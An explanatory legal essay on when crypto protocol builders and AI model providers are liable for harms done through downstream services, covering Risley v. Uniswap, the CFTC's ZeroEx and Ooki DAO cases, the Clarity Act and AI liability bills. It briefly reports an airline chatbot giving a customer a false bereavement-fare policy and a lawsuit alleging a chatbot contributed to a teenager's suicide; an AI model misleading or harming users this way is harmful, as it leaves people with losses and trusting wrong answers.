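# Liability of infrastructure providers for harm done through downstream applications: crypto protocols and AI models

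## The layers of crypto and AI services, and the legal routes to each layer

An infrastructure provider is a person or firm that supplies a general layer that others use to build services or to act. In crypto, the layer may be a trading protocol, a set of programs on a shared ledger that lets strangers swap digital coins without a broker. In artificial intelligence, it is usually a model that one firm has trained and other businesses build into their products. Courts, regulators and legislators in the United States and the European Union are still working out when a provider is legally responsible for harm that others do through its layer.

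Two American cases raise the question of whether a company should be held responsible for what happens downstream, that is, nearer the end user or the person harmed. In September 2023 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and other derivatives, penalised a San Francisco company in *In the Matter of ZeroEx, Inc.* (2023) because visitors to its trading website could buy tokens, issued by an unrelated firm, that roughly doubled the gains and losses on bitcoin or ether. In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), allowed a mother to sue Google as well as a chatbot company over her fourteen-year-old son's suicide. Google did not run the chatbot, but the suit against it was allowed on the allegation that the chatbot was built on its technology.

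The two cases raise that question for different purposes. The ZeroEx order names no customer who lost money. It was made under the Commodity Exchange Act, which generally bars anyone from doing business in such products with ordinary retail customers off a registered exchange, whether or not a customer is harmed. ZeroEx settled for a $200,000 penalty, payable to the regulator, without admitting or denying the findings. Garcia sued over her son's death. Her claims, as Tech Policy Press lists them, include strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death, and each requires her to link his death to something the defendants made or did.

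In most crypto cases, the state punishes unlicensed activity and nobody has to prove an injury, whereas in most AI cases an injured person or a bereaved family seeks redress. A precedent from one field therefore rarely settles a case in the other. A regulator that proves a company operated a protocol has shown that the company needed a licence, but not who caused a trader's loss. The questions of who could see the trouble and who could have stopped it apply in both fields, and the answers depend on the layer.

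### Who sees and controls each layer

The U.S. Treasury's *Illicit Finance Risk Assessment of Decentralized Finance* (2023) divides crypto services into four layers. The bottom layer is the blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. The operators of those computers, called validators, confirm each transaction before it is recorded. The second layer is the coins and tokens that circulate on the blockchain. The third is smart contracts, programs stored on the blockchain that run when someone calls them. A protocol is a set of smart contracts that together provide a service such as trading. A smart contract is immutable if nobody can change it, but some operators keep administrator keys, credentials that let the holder change or pause a protocol or move the funds in it. In other protocols, a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), a group that governs the protocol by votes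 of token holders, decides how to use the keys. The top layer is the front end, the website or app through which most people reach the protocol. Users pay from a wallet, which holds the credentials to their coins. A service is non-custodial if its operator never holds or controls users' funds.

In AI the layers are mostly companies. The model provider trains a general-purpose model and makes it available to others. A fine-tuner may then train it further for a particular task, and a deployer builds it into a product or uses it to serve others. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) separates these last two roles because the fine-tuner alters the model, while the deployer shapes how people encounter it. One company can fill every role. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, compares systems that a firm builds in-house with those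 that call another firm's model over the internet and those that a supplier tunes for a customer. The last layer consists of the user and the person harmed, who are often different people. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, cite research on recorded AI incidents in which the victims were frequently third parties or whole groups. The EU's AI Act uses "deployer" differently, to mean the professional user of a system, which Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, find unhelpful.

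Each party has its own view of events and its own means of intervening.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Validators of a blockchain | Every transaction, by address and not by name | Which transactions enter the ledger; on some chains, funds at a chosen address |
| Issuer of a token | Transfers of its token | With some tokens, the holdings at a chosen address |
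| Holder of administrator keys, or the DAO that directs them | Activity in the protocol | Code, pauses and deposited funds, as far as the contracts allow; nothing if they are immutable |
| Operator of a front end | Visits to its site and the products on it | Listings and access through the site, but not direct use of the contracts |
| Wallet user | Own holdings | Own coins, until they go into someone else's contract |
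| Provider of a hosted model, which stays on its own servers | Requests to the model, often without their setting | The model's behaviour and any customer's access |
| Provider of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify | Little or nothing once others run their own copies | Its own later releases |
| Fine-tuner | Its own training examples and tests | The behaviour of its version |
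| Deployer | Its customers and the setting of use | The product, its safeguards and customers' access, but not a hosted model underneath |
| User | Own purpose | Own requests |
| Person harmed | Often nothing until the harm occurs | Usually nothing |

The labels crypto services give themselves are a poor guide to these powers. Treasury concluded that many such services are decentralized more in name than in fact, and later evidence points the same way for blockchains themselves. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) cites a scan of 166 blockchains in which 16 had working functions for freezing funds and another 19 could have added them with fairly small changes. After the 2025 hack of the Cetus service, the Sui network used such a function to freeze $162 million of stolen assets. At a higher layer, the CFTC found that the operator of Deridex, a derivatives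 protocol, could update the contract code and suspend users, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

Letting token holders vote does not necessarily spread this power. Treasury cites an analysis of several large DAOs in which fewer than 1% of holders had 90% of the votes. Low turnout is one reason, and voting rules are another. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) examined these rules in 48 DAOs with the largest treasuries and found that token registration, staking (locking tokens up) and delegation, which are meant to make voting safer or easier, can concentrate voting power. A court looking for somebody who controls a DAO may therefore find a few people, even if the DAO was marketed as being run by thousands.

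A front end can matter even when its operator has no power over the contracts. On Polymarket, where people bet on future events, users could in theory deal directly with the smart contracts, but only the website identified the event each bet referred to.

In AI, the parties' knowledge is as fragmented as their control. Reed and colleagues write that developers know their models' limits and failure modes but not how customers will use them. Deployers are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they adapt the model to the setting where the harm occurs. Users know their own purposes but may know nothing of flaws found further up the chain, partly because firms keep such findings confidential. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites a term for this, "accountability horizon", which means that a firm can see little of the chain beyond the companies it has contracted with.

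A provider can also change a system without notifying the deployer whose product relies on it, as Allmendinger and colleagues point out. AI agents, which pursue a goal by taking actions themselves, lengthen the chain further. An agent can create other agents, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) warns that the person legally responsible for them may not know they exist.

### The legal routes

An AI system is not a legal person, as Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, so every claim must ultimately be made against a human being or an organisation. American law has several routes to holding them liable, and these require very different proof.

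The most direct route is a licensing rule. Some activities, such as dealing in futures and transmitting money for others, require registration, and a firm that does them without registering breaks the law by its own conduct. The CFTC used this route against ZeroEx. A third party had created the tokens, but the order treats ZeroEx as having itself run an unlawful business in them, and it contains no finding that the company knew the tokens were unlawful.

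Knowledge is central to secondary liability, which is liability for helping or causing someone else's wrong. For aiding and abetting, the most common form, the Florida court in Garcia's case required an underlying wrong, the helper's actual knowledge of it, and substantial assistance. Carelessly missing warning signs is not enough, and neither is providing a generic, routine business service. The court gave the example of a claim against Wells Fargo over a customer's Ponzi scheme. An appeals court had let that claim go ahead because the plaintiff alleged that the bank's own fraud investigator had looked into the accounts and quickly concluded that something unusual was going on.

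A claim in negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, can succeed without such knowledge. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a loss of a kind closely enough connected to it. In one scenario that Nguyen and colleagues gave to mock jurors, scammers used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. To recover from the company behind the voice tool, the victims would need to identify a precaution that a careful company would have taken and persuade a jury that it would have stopped the scam.

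Under strict product liability, the claimant does not have to prove a lack of care, but must still prove that the product had a defect and that the defect caused the harm. This liability can also apply to companies other than the seller of the finished product. In Florida, a component maker is liable if the component was itself defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into a product, and the integration made the product defective and so caused the harm. Ordinary cooperation is not enough: an earlier ruling held that a supplier that designed seats jointly with Saturn had not, by that alone, substantially participated in integrating them into Saturn's cars. Garcia says that Google was a component maker in this sense. A Google spokesperson, quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, denied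 that Google had created any part of the app.

Vicarious liability makes one party liable for another's wrong because of their relationship, as an employer is for wrongs an employee commits at work. In crypto, that relationship may be membership in a group that governs a protocol. In 2022 the CFTC found that the Ooki DAO, which had taken over the bZx trading protocol, was an unincorporated association, and that two founders who took an active part in it were personally liable for its violations. On that reasoning, a person who helps govern a protocol by voting may also be personally liable for its violations.

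### Dividing the damages

When an injury claim succeeds against more than one defendant, the liability rule determines how much the victim can collect from each, and therefore who bears the loss if one of them is insolvent. Suppose the damages are $100,000, and a jury finds a rich model provider 10% at fault and an insolvent deployer 90%. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the victim collects $10,000 from the provider and nothing from the deployer. Under joint and several liability, the victim may collect the whole $100,000 from the provider. The provider may then seek $90,000 in contribution from the deployer, but will not get it.

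Some states take a middle course, as Nguyen and colleagues describe, and hold a defendant liable for the whole sum only if its share of the fault reaches a threshold, most commonly 50% or 51%. Under a 51% rule, the provider in the example pays only its $10,000 share. If the jury had put its fault at 50%, it would pay $50,000, and at 51% it could have to pay the full $100,000.

This rule matters especially to infrastructure providers because the people who misuse their layers are often judgment-proof, meaning too poor or too hard to find to pay what a court awards. A provider and a deployer can agree by contract on who will reimburse whom, but, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes, such contracts do not allocate the loss to the person harmed, and a promise of reimbursement from a bankrupt firm is worth very little. These problems do not arise in a licensing case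 like ZeroEx's, where the penalty is not a share of anybody's loss.

### Four views of who should answer

On one view, whoever misuses a tool is responsible, and its builder is not unless the builder knowingly took part. On another, whoever runs the service is responsible. Ian McGinley, then the CFTC's director of enforcement, stated the principle behind this second view in a remark CryptoSlate reported in 2023: an unlawful transaction does not become lawful because a smart contract carries it out. Lawyers for injured users, including Garcia's, want model providers to be liable in the way manufacturers are for their products and components. Reed and colleagues favor dividing responsibility by role, according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. Much of the disagreement is about how much control a provider keeps after release, how much it must know about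 misuse, and which division of liability would prevent the most harm.

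## The view that whoever misuses the tool should answer, not whoever built it

Hayden Adams, who invented the trading protocol Uniswap, took this view in March 2026, after a judge dismissed a lawsuit against him and his company. He wrote that when scammers use open-source smart contracts, "the scammers are liable, not the open source devs" (The Block, *Uniswap wins full dismissal in long-running scam token class action*, 2026). *Risley v. Uniswap Ruling*, from the advocacy group DeFi Education Fund, states the principle that the developer of neutral, decentralized software should not be liable when a third party misuses it.

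People who hold this view argue that someone who writes a contract for swapping any token for any other cannot judge in advance the tokens that strangers will create later and, if the contract is immutable, cannot remove a bad one afterwards. They also argue that liability would discourage people from publishing free tools. Someone who releases such a tool may earn nothing from its use, so even a small chance of having to pay for other people's frauds can outweigh every reason to publish it. Large firms with legal departments would carry on, and so would anonymous developers whom no court can reach, but volunteers who sign their work would stop. Summer Mersinger, then a CFTC commissioner, raised related worries in dissents from the agency's cases.

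Their last argument is that making the builder pay as well as the scammer punishes somebody who did not decide to lie. The scammer made that decision and keeps the money, and fraud law already covers that.

### Code as speech

In the United States, the argument also has a constitutional form. Programmers read one another's source code to learn how something works, so publishing it communicates ideas, which the First Amendment protects. Federal appeals courts have accepted at least that source code is protected speech. The Sixth Circuit held this in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which a law professor challenged export rules that kept him from posting encryption programs online.

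Code that counts as speech can still be restricted. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that code is speech but upheld an order that barred a website from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. The court reasoned that the order targeted what the program did when run, not any idea it expressed. Governments therefore have more room to restrict code for what it does than for what it communicates.

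The argument is strongest for someone who only publishes. It is much weaker for someone who also runs a website, holds administrator keys or collects fees, because those are business activities rather than writing. Roman Storm, a developer of the privacy tool Tornado Cash, made the argument in fighting his prosecution, where the distinction between publishing and running a business mattered a good deal. In the leading civil case on misuse of a protocol, the builders won on other grounds.

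### Risley v. Uniswap

Uniswap is a set of smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. Its users trade against a liquidity pool, which holds two kinds of token, instead of with one another. Judge Katherine Polk Failla (2023) explained in *Risley v. Universal Navigation Inc* that the price is set by keeping the quantity of one token multiplied by the quantity of the other constant. Anyone can create a token and open a pool for it without an identity check.

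Suppose a scammer opens a pool with 10 ether, Ethereum's own coin, and 1,000,000 units of a token created that morning. The pool keeps the product of the two amounts at 10,000,000. A buyer pays in 10 ether, which brings the pool to 20 ether, so the buyer receives 500,000 tokens and 500,000 remain (leaving out the 0.3% trading fee). The price has quadrupled, from 0.00001 to 0.00004 ether, which makes the token look successful. The scammer, who supplied the whole pool, then withdraws the 20 ether and the remaining tokens, leaving the buyer with 500,000 tokens and nobody to sell them to.

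This is called a rug pull. In a pump and dump, the issuer gives itself a large amount of the token before the launch, promotes the token and sells at the peak. Uniswap's contracts work the same way in both schemes as they do in an honest pool. Some issuers also wrote their token's contract to trap buyers; according to the complaint, the issuers of a token called SAM disabled the function for selling it.

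Six people who had bought such tokens between December 2020 and March 2022 filed a complaint covering about forty of them. Since the issuers were mostly anonymous, the buyers had, in Failla's words, "an identifiable injury but no identifiable defendant". They sued Uniswap Labs (the company that developed the protocol), Adams, the Uniswap Foundation and three venture capital firms that had invested in Labs.

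**The securities claims, 2023.** The plaintiffs first relied on federal securities law. One statute lets a buyer undo a contract that itself violates the Securities Exchange Act. They argued that every trade was an unlawful contract with Uniswap, because Uniswap had not registered as an exchange or a broker. Another makes the seller of an unregistered security liable to the buyer, and they argued that Uniswap was the seller.

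Failla dismissed both claims in August 2023, assuming without deciding that the tokens were securities. She found that Uniswap's contracts could be carried out lawfully, as when somebody swaps ether for a token that tracks bitcoin, and that the fraud lay in what the issuers did with their own tokens. A defendant is legally a seller only if it passes title to the buyer or successfully solicits the purchase for gain, and she found that the defendants had done neither.

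Much of the argument was about analogies. The plaintiffs compared Uniswap to a company whose self-driving cars have a flaw that kills people. Failla thought it was more like a payment app such as Venmo that someone uses to pay for drugs, and she saw merit in the defendants' comparison to a self-driving car that a third party takes to a bank robbery. The choice of analogy largely decides the case, because a flawed car causes harm by not working as its maker intended, whereas Uniswap's contracts worked as intended for honest and dishonest users alike.

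The Second Circuit agreed in February 2025 in *Risley v. Universal Navigation Inc.*, repeating Failla's remark that it "defies logic" to hold the drafter of a smart contract liable under the Exchange Act for a third party's misuse of the platform. The three judges also adopted her comparison with the New York Stock Exchange and the NASDAQ, which are not liable as facilitators when somebody sells a fraudulent stock on them.

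Two differences weaken Uniswap's comparison to a stock exchange: stock exchanges are registered, and they set conditions for listing a company, while Uniswap's pools were open to any anonymous issuer. A large part of the plaintiffs' complaint was that Uniswap should have registered, and the Second Circuit did not decide that question.

The DeFi Education Fund called the decision a massive win and read it as establishing a general principle that developers do not answer for misuse. The group is not neutral. According to the complaint, it came out of a 2021 proposal to Uniswap's token holders, which set aside a million of their tokens for it. The decision is narrower than the group's reading. It concerns two securities statutes and never mentions the First Amendment, and as a summary order it does not bind later courts. The Second Circuit also sent the plaintiffs' state law claims back to Failla,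 who should have considered them.

The plaintiffs dropped the securities claims and sued Labs and Adams under state law for aiding and abetting fraud and negligent misrepresentation, for unjust enrichment, and for breaking the consumer protection laws of three states. On 2 March 2026 Failla dismissed all the claims with prejudice, so the plaintiffs may not bring them again.

New York's test for aiding and abetting fraud has the same three parts as the one the Florida court used in Garcia's case, and the claim against Uniswap failed on two of them, actual knowledge and substantial assistance. The plaintiffs had evidence that Uniswap knew about scams in general, including warnings on social media and a report on scam tokens on the exchange, but none of it mentioned the tokens they had bought, according to Perkins Coie's *New York District Court Dismisses ‘Scam Token’ State Law Claims* (2026).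 Some of them had complained to Uniswap, but only after losing their money, so their complaints could not show that Uniswap knew of the fraud in time to help carry it out or conceal it. National Law Review's *Token Fraud Decision Sets Limits on Crypto Platform Liability* (2026) recounts this reasoning and the judge's response to the plaintiffs' fallback argument that Uniswap had deliberately avoided finding out. That would require Uniswap to have suspected a particular fact, realized that it was probably true, and held back from checking so that it could deny knowing it, which the plaintiffs had not alleged.

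Failla held that "merely creating an environment where fraud could exist" does not amount to helping a fraud. A bank does not substantially assist a money launderer who uses an account there, and WhatsApp does not substantially assist a drug dealer who arranges a sale by message. A plaintiff has to point to affirmative help, concealment, or a failure to act when required to. A failure to act counts only if the defendant meant it to aid the fraud, or consciously and recklessly disregarded a duty. Croke Fairchild's *Platform ≠ Participant* (2026) traces the approach to *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the Supreme Court's decision on whether social media companies had aided a terrorist attack.

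The negligent misrepresentation claim also failed because it lacked the same two elements. Unjust enrichment requires a benefit. Uniswap's code included a switch that would divert part of each trading fee to the protocol, but the plaintiffs did not allege that anyone had collected such fees during the period covered by their suit. The consumer claims failed partly because Uniswap had warned users about scams, and partly because the plaintiffs attributed their losses to what the issuers had said and done.

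### What Risley does not settle

Specific and timely notice is the clearest opening for holding a builder liable. If someone had shown Uniswap convincing evidence about one token while it was still attracting buyers, and Uniswap had then promoted or concealed that token, the claim would have looked quite different. Those facts would resemble the Wells Fargo case that the Florida court cited in Garcia's suit, in which the bank's own investigator had looked at the suspect accounts.

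Fees may matter too. Failla rejected the enrichment claim because the plaintiffs alleged no payment, so her ruling gives little guidance on a provider that takes a cut of every transaction. She also was not deciding an ordinary negligence claim or a claim that a defective product had injured somebody. In 2023 she had said that the scams were not analogous to a manufacturing defect, so a plaintiff who does allege a defect is in a different position. Her decision applies state law in a federal trial court, so New York courts do not have to follow it.

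The claim that a builder cannot police what others do was true of Uniswap's contracts, which were immutable. But Labs also ran the best-known website for reaching them, and in July 2021 it removed a number of tokens from that site. Three of the six plaintiffs traded through the site, using the browsers inside their wallets. If Labs had known which tokens were scams, it could have kept them off the page these three used, though people could still have traded them by other routes. The case for leaving builders alone is therefore much stronger for the contracts than for the website.

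### The Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act and the Clarity Act

In 2023 Failla had told the plaintiffs to take their concerns to Congress. Supporters of builders were already asking Congress to protect builders by statute. In 2026 they sought that protection mainly through the U.S. Senate's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act* (2026), a bill of more than 600 pages on the regulation of crypto markets. Three sections of the July 2026 text deal with developers.

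Section 10604, the Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act, concerns money transmission. Carrying on money transmission without a licence is a federal crime, and prosecutors used that criminal statute against Storm. The section protects a "non-controlling developer or provider", defined as one who, in the regular course of operations, has neither the legal right nor the "unilateral and independent ability" to control, initiate or carry out transactions in users' assets without a third party's approval, consent or direction. A developer who can move users' coins alone does not meet this definition. One who shares the keys with an independent key holder, so that neither can act without the other, might meet it, though that is a generous reading of "non-controlling".

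The government could not treat a developer who meets the definition as a money transmitter under existing federal statutes. From the day of enactment, it also could not impose a substantially similar registration requirement solely because the developer had written or published blockchain software, supplied tools that let customers keep their own assets, or provided infrastructure support.

The next clause still allows the prosecution of a person who specifically intends to transfer funds for somebody else, knowing that the funds come from a crime or are meant to support one. Other clauses keep existing law in force for conduct the section does not cover, and allow states to enforce laws consistent with it.

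Section 10601 would amend the securities laws so that validating transactions, operating a node (a computer that helps run a blockchain) and similar support work would not by themselves bring anyone under the Securities Act or the Exchange Act. Under the Exchange Act, the same would hold for developing or publishing a blockchain system or wallet software. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would decide by rule when someone who administers a trading protocol, or provides a user interface for one, is exempt. Its rules would have to protect the right to create, publish and use code consistently with the First Amendment, which brings the code-as-speech argument into the bill. The SEC would keep its powers against fraud and manipulation. State securities, commodities and digital asset laws would no longer apply to the protected activities, except for state powers against fraud, manipulation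 and money laundering. The section would cover both past and future conduct.

Section 20209, which amends the Commodity Exchange Act, goes further. It would protect people who administer or maintain a trading protocol as well as those who write one, so long as the purpose is a spot trade, meaning an immediate purchase or sale of a digital commodity. Leveraged products of the kind that got ZeroEx into trouble are not spot trades, so the clause would do little to protect a company in its position. The section would also protect only those user interfaces that let a user read and access data about a blockchain. The CFTC would keep its powers against fraud, manipulation and false reporting.

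None of the three sections would have decided *Risley*, because they limit registration and regulation, and the claims that Failla dismissed in 2026 were for fraud, unjust enrichment and deception under state law. A developer fully protected by the bill could still be sued for aiding a fraud, and would have to defeat the suit in court as Uniswap did.

The sharpest opposition came from law enforcement. In *Regulating the Digital-Asset Marketplace and CLARITY* (July 2026), the National Sheriffs' Association urged the Senate to delete section 10604. The sheriffs argued that this section and section 10301, which concerns trading protocols, would together free mixers and similar services from the duties to register, identify customers and report suspicious transactions, even though the sole purpose of such services is to hide where money went. They also objected that several sections would freeze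 regulators' powers while criminals kept adapting.

The sheriffs call this a "blanket exemption", which overstates it, given the control test and the surviving offence for people who knowingly move criminal money. Their better point is that prosecutors prove intent after the money has gone, whereas registration and customer checks are supposed to stop it from moving. For non-controlling developers, the bill would keep the offence but remove much of the law meant to prevent the transfers.

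They also offered alternatives. One, from Senator Catherine Cortez Masto, would deny the exemption based on factors such as custody of users' assets, the ability to transact, and compensation. Another would limit it to low-risk participants such as node operators. For trading protocols, the sheriffs suggested placing anti-money-laundering duties on any business that has employees, earns at least $1 million a year in relation to a platform, seeks to increase the platform's traffic, and either can propose changes to it or played a significant role in developing or running it. That test would exempt a volunteer who publishes code but would probably cover a company like Uniswap Labs, if it earned enough.

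On 15 September 2026 the bill failed to advance in the Senate, where it needed 60 votes and lost 49 to 50. All the Democrats and four Republicans opposed it, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). The bill will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Without it, American developers have to rely on the courts' reading of older statutes.

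### "Regulate uses, not models"

In *US judge rules crypto platforms aren't responsible when scammers use them*, a CryptoSlate report on the 2026 dismissal, Matos suggested that the ruling's reasoning could spread to app stores and AI. The AI industry already had its own version of the argument by then, usually a slogan about regulating uses rather than models.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng, a founder of the Google Brain research team, defended this view in 2024 by comparing general-purpose AI models to electric motors. A motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng argued that if the law held motor makers liable for every harmful use, they would stop making motors or make them too weak to be useful, so lawmakers should regulate the bomb instead. On this account, the deployer decides what to build with a model and is the one who can see whether the application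 is dangerous.

Ng was arguing against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as mass casualties, and to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that the bill based its requirements on a model's size and cost rather than on whether anyone was using it in a high-risk setting, which is close to Ng's complaint. He did not adopt the whole view, though, and a year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents.

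Later bills extended the argument from regulation to liability. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in Congress in June 2025, would protect AI developers from civil suits over errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their product to serve clients. The professional would remain responsible. In return, the developer would have to publish documentation of how the model works and where it fails, and the protection would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. Illinois's SB 3444, a 2026 bill that OpenAI supported, would shield developers of the most advanced models, known as frontier models, from liability for harms on the scale of a hundred deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and must have published its safety and transparency reports.

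The Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act would protect crypto developers who give up control over users' assets, whereas the AI bills would protect developers who make disclosures, even if they keep full control of a hosted model. The argument that a builder cannot police every use therefore supports the AI bills less well, except where the model is open-weight.

A second difference is that Uniswap's contracts applied one formula to every token and contained no statement about any of them, whereas a model writes the answer a user relies on. The comparison with a payment app seems fair when a criminal uses a model to write a convincing scam, but it fails when an ordinary user asks an ordinary question and the model's answer causes the harm, because nobody has misused the tool.

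*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024, was a case of this second kind, and the deployer had to pay. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced fare within 90 days. The airline's real policy, given on another page of the site, allowed no claims after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund. It suggested to the tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, rejected this. He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its answers accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one page of the site over another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including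 interest and fees.

Supporters of regulating uses can fairly cite this result. The airline that deployed the chatbot knew its own refund policy, could have tested the answers against it, and was easy to find and sue. No one had to investigate the underlying software, so the case offers little guidance on the supplier's liability. Moffatt also sued only the airline, the sum was small, and the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts.

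### When the wrongdoer cannot be found or cannot pay

Air Canada could easily pay C$812, but the usual objection to this view is that people who misuse a tool are often judgment-proof. Telling victims to sue them then amounts to saying that there will be no compensation. In *Risley*, for example, the plaintiffs sued Uniswap because they did not know who had issued the tokens, as Perkins Coie notes in describing how hard it is for victims of such scams to recover anything. The family deceived by a cloned voice, in the scenario that Nguyen and colleagues gave their mock jurors, would face the same difficulty with the scammers.

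Failla reasoned in 2023 that being unable to find the person who wronged you does not make somebody else liable. As a matter of fault, that is hard to dispute. A large firm has not committed fraud just because the actual fraudster has vanished, and if courts decided otherwise, the richest company near any wrong would end up paying for it.

But the issuers' anonymity was partly a result of Uniswap's design. Failla attributed it to the protocol's own "anonymization function", and Uniswap's openness to unidentified issuers was part of what drew them there. A builder who chooses to let strangers sell to the public anonymously has helped create the situation in which only the builder can be sued. This weakens the claim that the builder had nothing to do with the victims' predicament, though it does not prove that the builder should pay for every scam, since the same openness served honest users,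 who were the larger group by the court's account. The drawback of holding only the misuser liable is that buyers bear the loss when the scammer has disappeared.

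## The view that whoever runs the service should answer: the CFTC's cases

An agency that enforces a registration rule has to find whoever runs the service, but not the scammer or even a victim. In a series of cases between 2022 and 2024, the CFTC took the position that a service that does the work of an exchange is an exchange, regardless of what software carries out the trades or what organisation is behind it.

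The argument starts from the customer, who can lose money on a leveraged bet as quickly through a smart contract as through a broker. Registered brokers and exchanges have to check who their customers are, watch for manipulation and keep customers' money separate from their own. The people behind an unregistered protocol do none of this unless they choose to. If moving trades into software removed these duties, every exchange would have a reason to do it, and those that kept following the rules would lose business to those that did not. The duties also fall naturally on the operator, because it usually collects the fees and, if it keeps administrator keys, can change or close the service.

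The Commodity Exchange Act suits this argument well because someone can break its retail rules without having created the product or being the customer's counterparty. The rules cover commodity trades that involve leverage, margin (a deposit that covers only part of the position) or financing from the seller's side, if the customer is not a professional or wealthy enough to count as one. The CFTC treats coins such as bitcoin and ether as commodities. Unless the buyer actually receives the commodity within 28 days, these trades must take place on a registered exchange. Off such an exchange, the Act forbids "any person" to offer them, carry them out, confirm them, or run a business that solicits or accepts orders for them.

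### From bZeroX to the Ooki DAO

Judge William Orrick summarized the CFTC's allegations in its best-known case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023). According to the agency, the company bZeroX ran the bZx Protocol on Ethereum from 2019. Anyone with a wallet could put up collateral, borrow from a pool of coins supplied by other users, and bet on the price of one coin against another. For example, someone who puts up $100 and borrows $200 to hold $300 of ether loses $30 of the deposit if ether falls by 10%.

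bZeroX advertised the protocol on a website, through which users could also reach it, charged fees and held the administrator keys. The people who supplied coins to the pool received, besides interest, BZRX tokens that let them vote on some questions about the protocol.

In August 2021 the company handed control to the token holders, organised as the bZx DAO, which later became the Ooki DAO. Users kept making the same trades and paying fees, which now went into the DAO's treasury. According to the CFTC, the founders believed the change would put the protocol beyond the reach of American regulators. One of them had told users on a call that the company would be unable to comply with regulators' requests because "we've given it all to the community".

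These facts strongly support the regulator's view, because the trades, the fees and the keys were the same before and after the transfer and only the owner had changed. If a change of owner were enough to avoid liability, a company could keep an unlawful business going by giving it to its customers.

On 22 September 2022 the CFTC acted against both owners, settling with bZeroX and its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, for $250,000 and suing the DAO in federal court. After the judgment, the CFTC (2023) explained that it had found the founders liable on two separate grounds, because they had controlled bZeroX and because they were members of the Ooki DAO and so liable for any debts arising from its violations. Liability for people who control a company that breaks the law was familiar, but liability for members of a DAO was new. The CFTC reached it by defining the DAO as the token holders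 who had voted on how to run the protocol, then applying the state-law principle that members of a for-profit unincorporated association are personally liable for its debts.

### Suing a DAO

A plaintiff normally has to deliver the lawsuit's papers to the defendant, but the Ooki DAO had no office or officers. The CFTC sent the papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted them in its online forum. The DeFi Education Fund, the venture capital firms Paradigm and a16z, and LeXpunK, a group of crypto lawyers, filed briefs opposing this. One of their arguments was that a DAO is a technology people use to coordinate, and that nobody can serve papers on a technology.

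Orrick told the CFTC to also serve at least one identifiable token holder, and it served Bean and Kistner. In December 2022 he ruled that service was complete. California law defines an unincorporated association as a group of two or more persons joined by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose, and he found that the CFTC had alleged enough for the Ooki DAO to meet that definition. He also found that the DAO knew about the lawsuit, so any failure to appear would be strategic.

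The DAO did not respond to the suit, so Orrick entered a default judgment on 8 June 2023. He first had to establish that an American court had power over a group whose members could live anywhere. Under the Commodity Exchange Act, the CFTC needed to show only that the DAO had sufficient contacts with the United States as a whole. Token holders had voted while in the country, and the founders had promoted the protocol or acted for the DAO from there.

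Orrick then asked whether the DAO was a "person". The Act defines the word to include "associations" but does not define that term. The groups that had filed briefs disagreed about whether the state or the federal definition should apply. He held that the DAO met both, so the choice did not matter.

Besides being a person, the DAO must have done something that the Act forbids. The CFTC alleged that the token holders, by voting, could update the code, pause trading and direct funds to users. Orrick reasoned that the DAO had therefore carried out the unlawful trades, by controlling the protocol and providing the platform and pool of coins that made them possible. The groups opposing the CFTC argued that voting on such matters is different from opening orders or entering positions for users. Orrick rejected this because the token holders controlled the administrator keys, and whoever used the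 keys governed the protocol. The CFTC would therefore have had a much weaker case against a DAO whose founders had destroyed the keys before handing over the tokens, although the DAO's website and fees would still have counted against it.

Orrick found that the DAO had committed three violations. It had run leveraged retail trades outside a registered exchange, acted as a futures commission merchant (a broker that takes customers' orders and money) without registering, and failed to identify its customers and guard against money laundering, as such a broker must. The maximum penalty was $214,514 per violation, and the CFTC asked for the maximum on all three, $643,542 in total. Counting one violation per provision rather than per trade kept the total small. Orrick noted that another court had imposed $31.8 million in a different CFTC case.

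He also banned the DAO from continuing the conduct and ordered its website taken down. The order extended to any outside company that hosted the site or provided its domain name. The CFTC had not accused those companies of breaking any law, and they owed no penalty. They had to act because they could take the site down and the DAO would not. Orrick thought closing it might be the only way to give the ban any effect. But closing a website does not remove smart contracts from Ethereum, and anyone who knew how to call them directly could still try.

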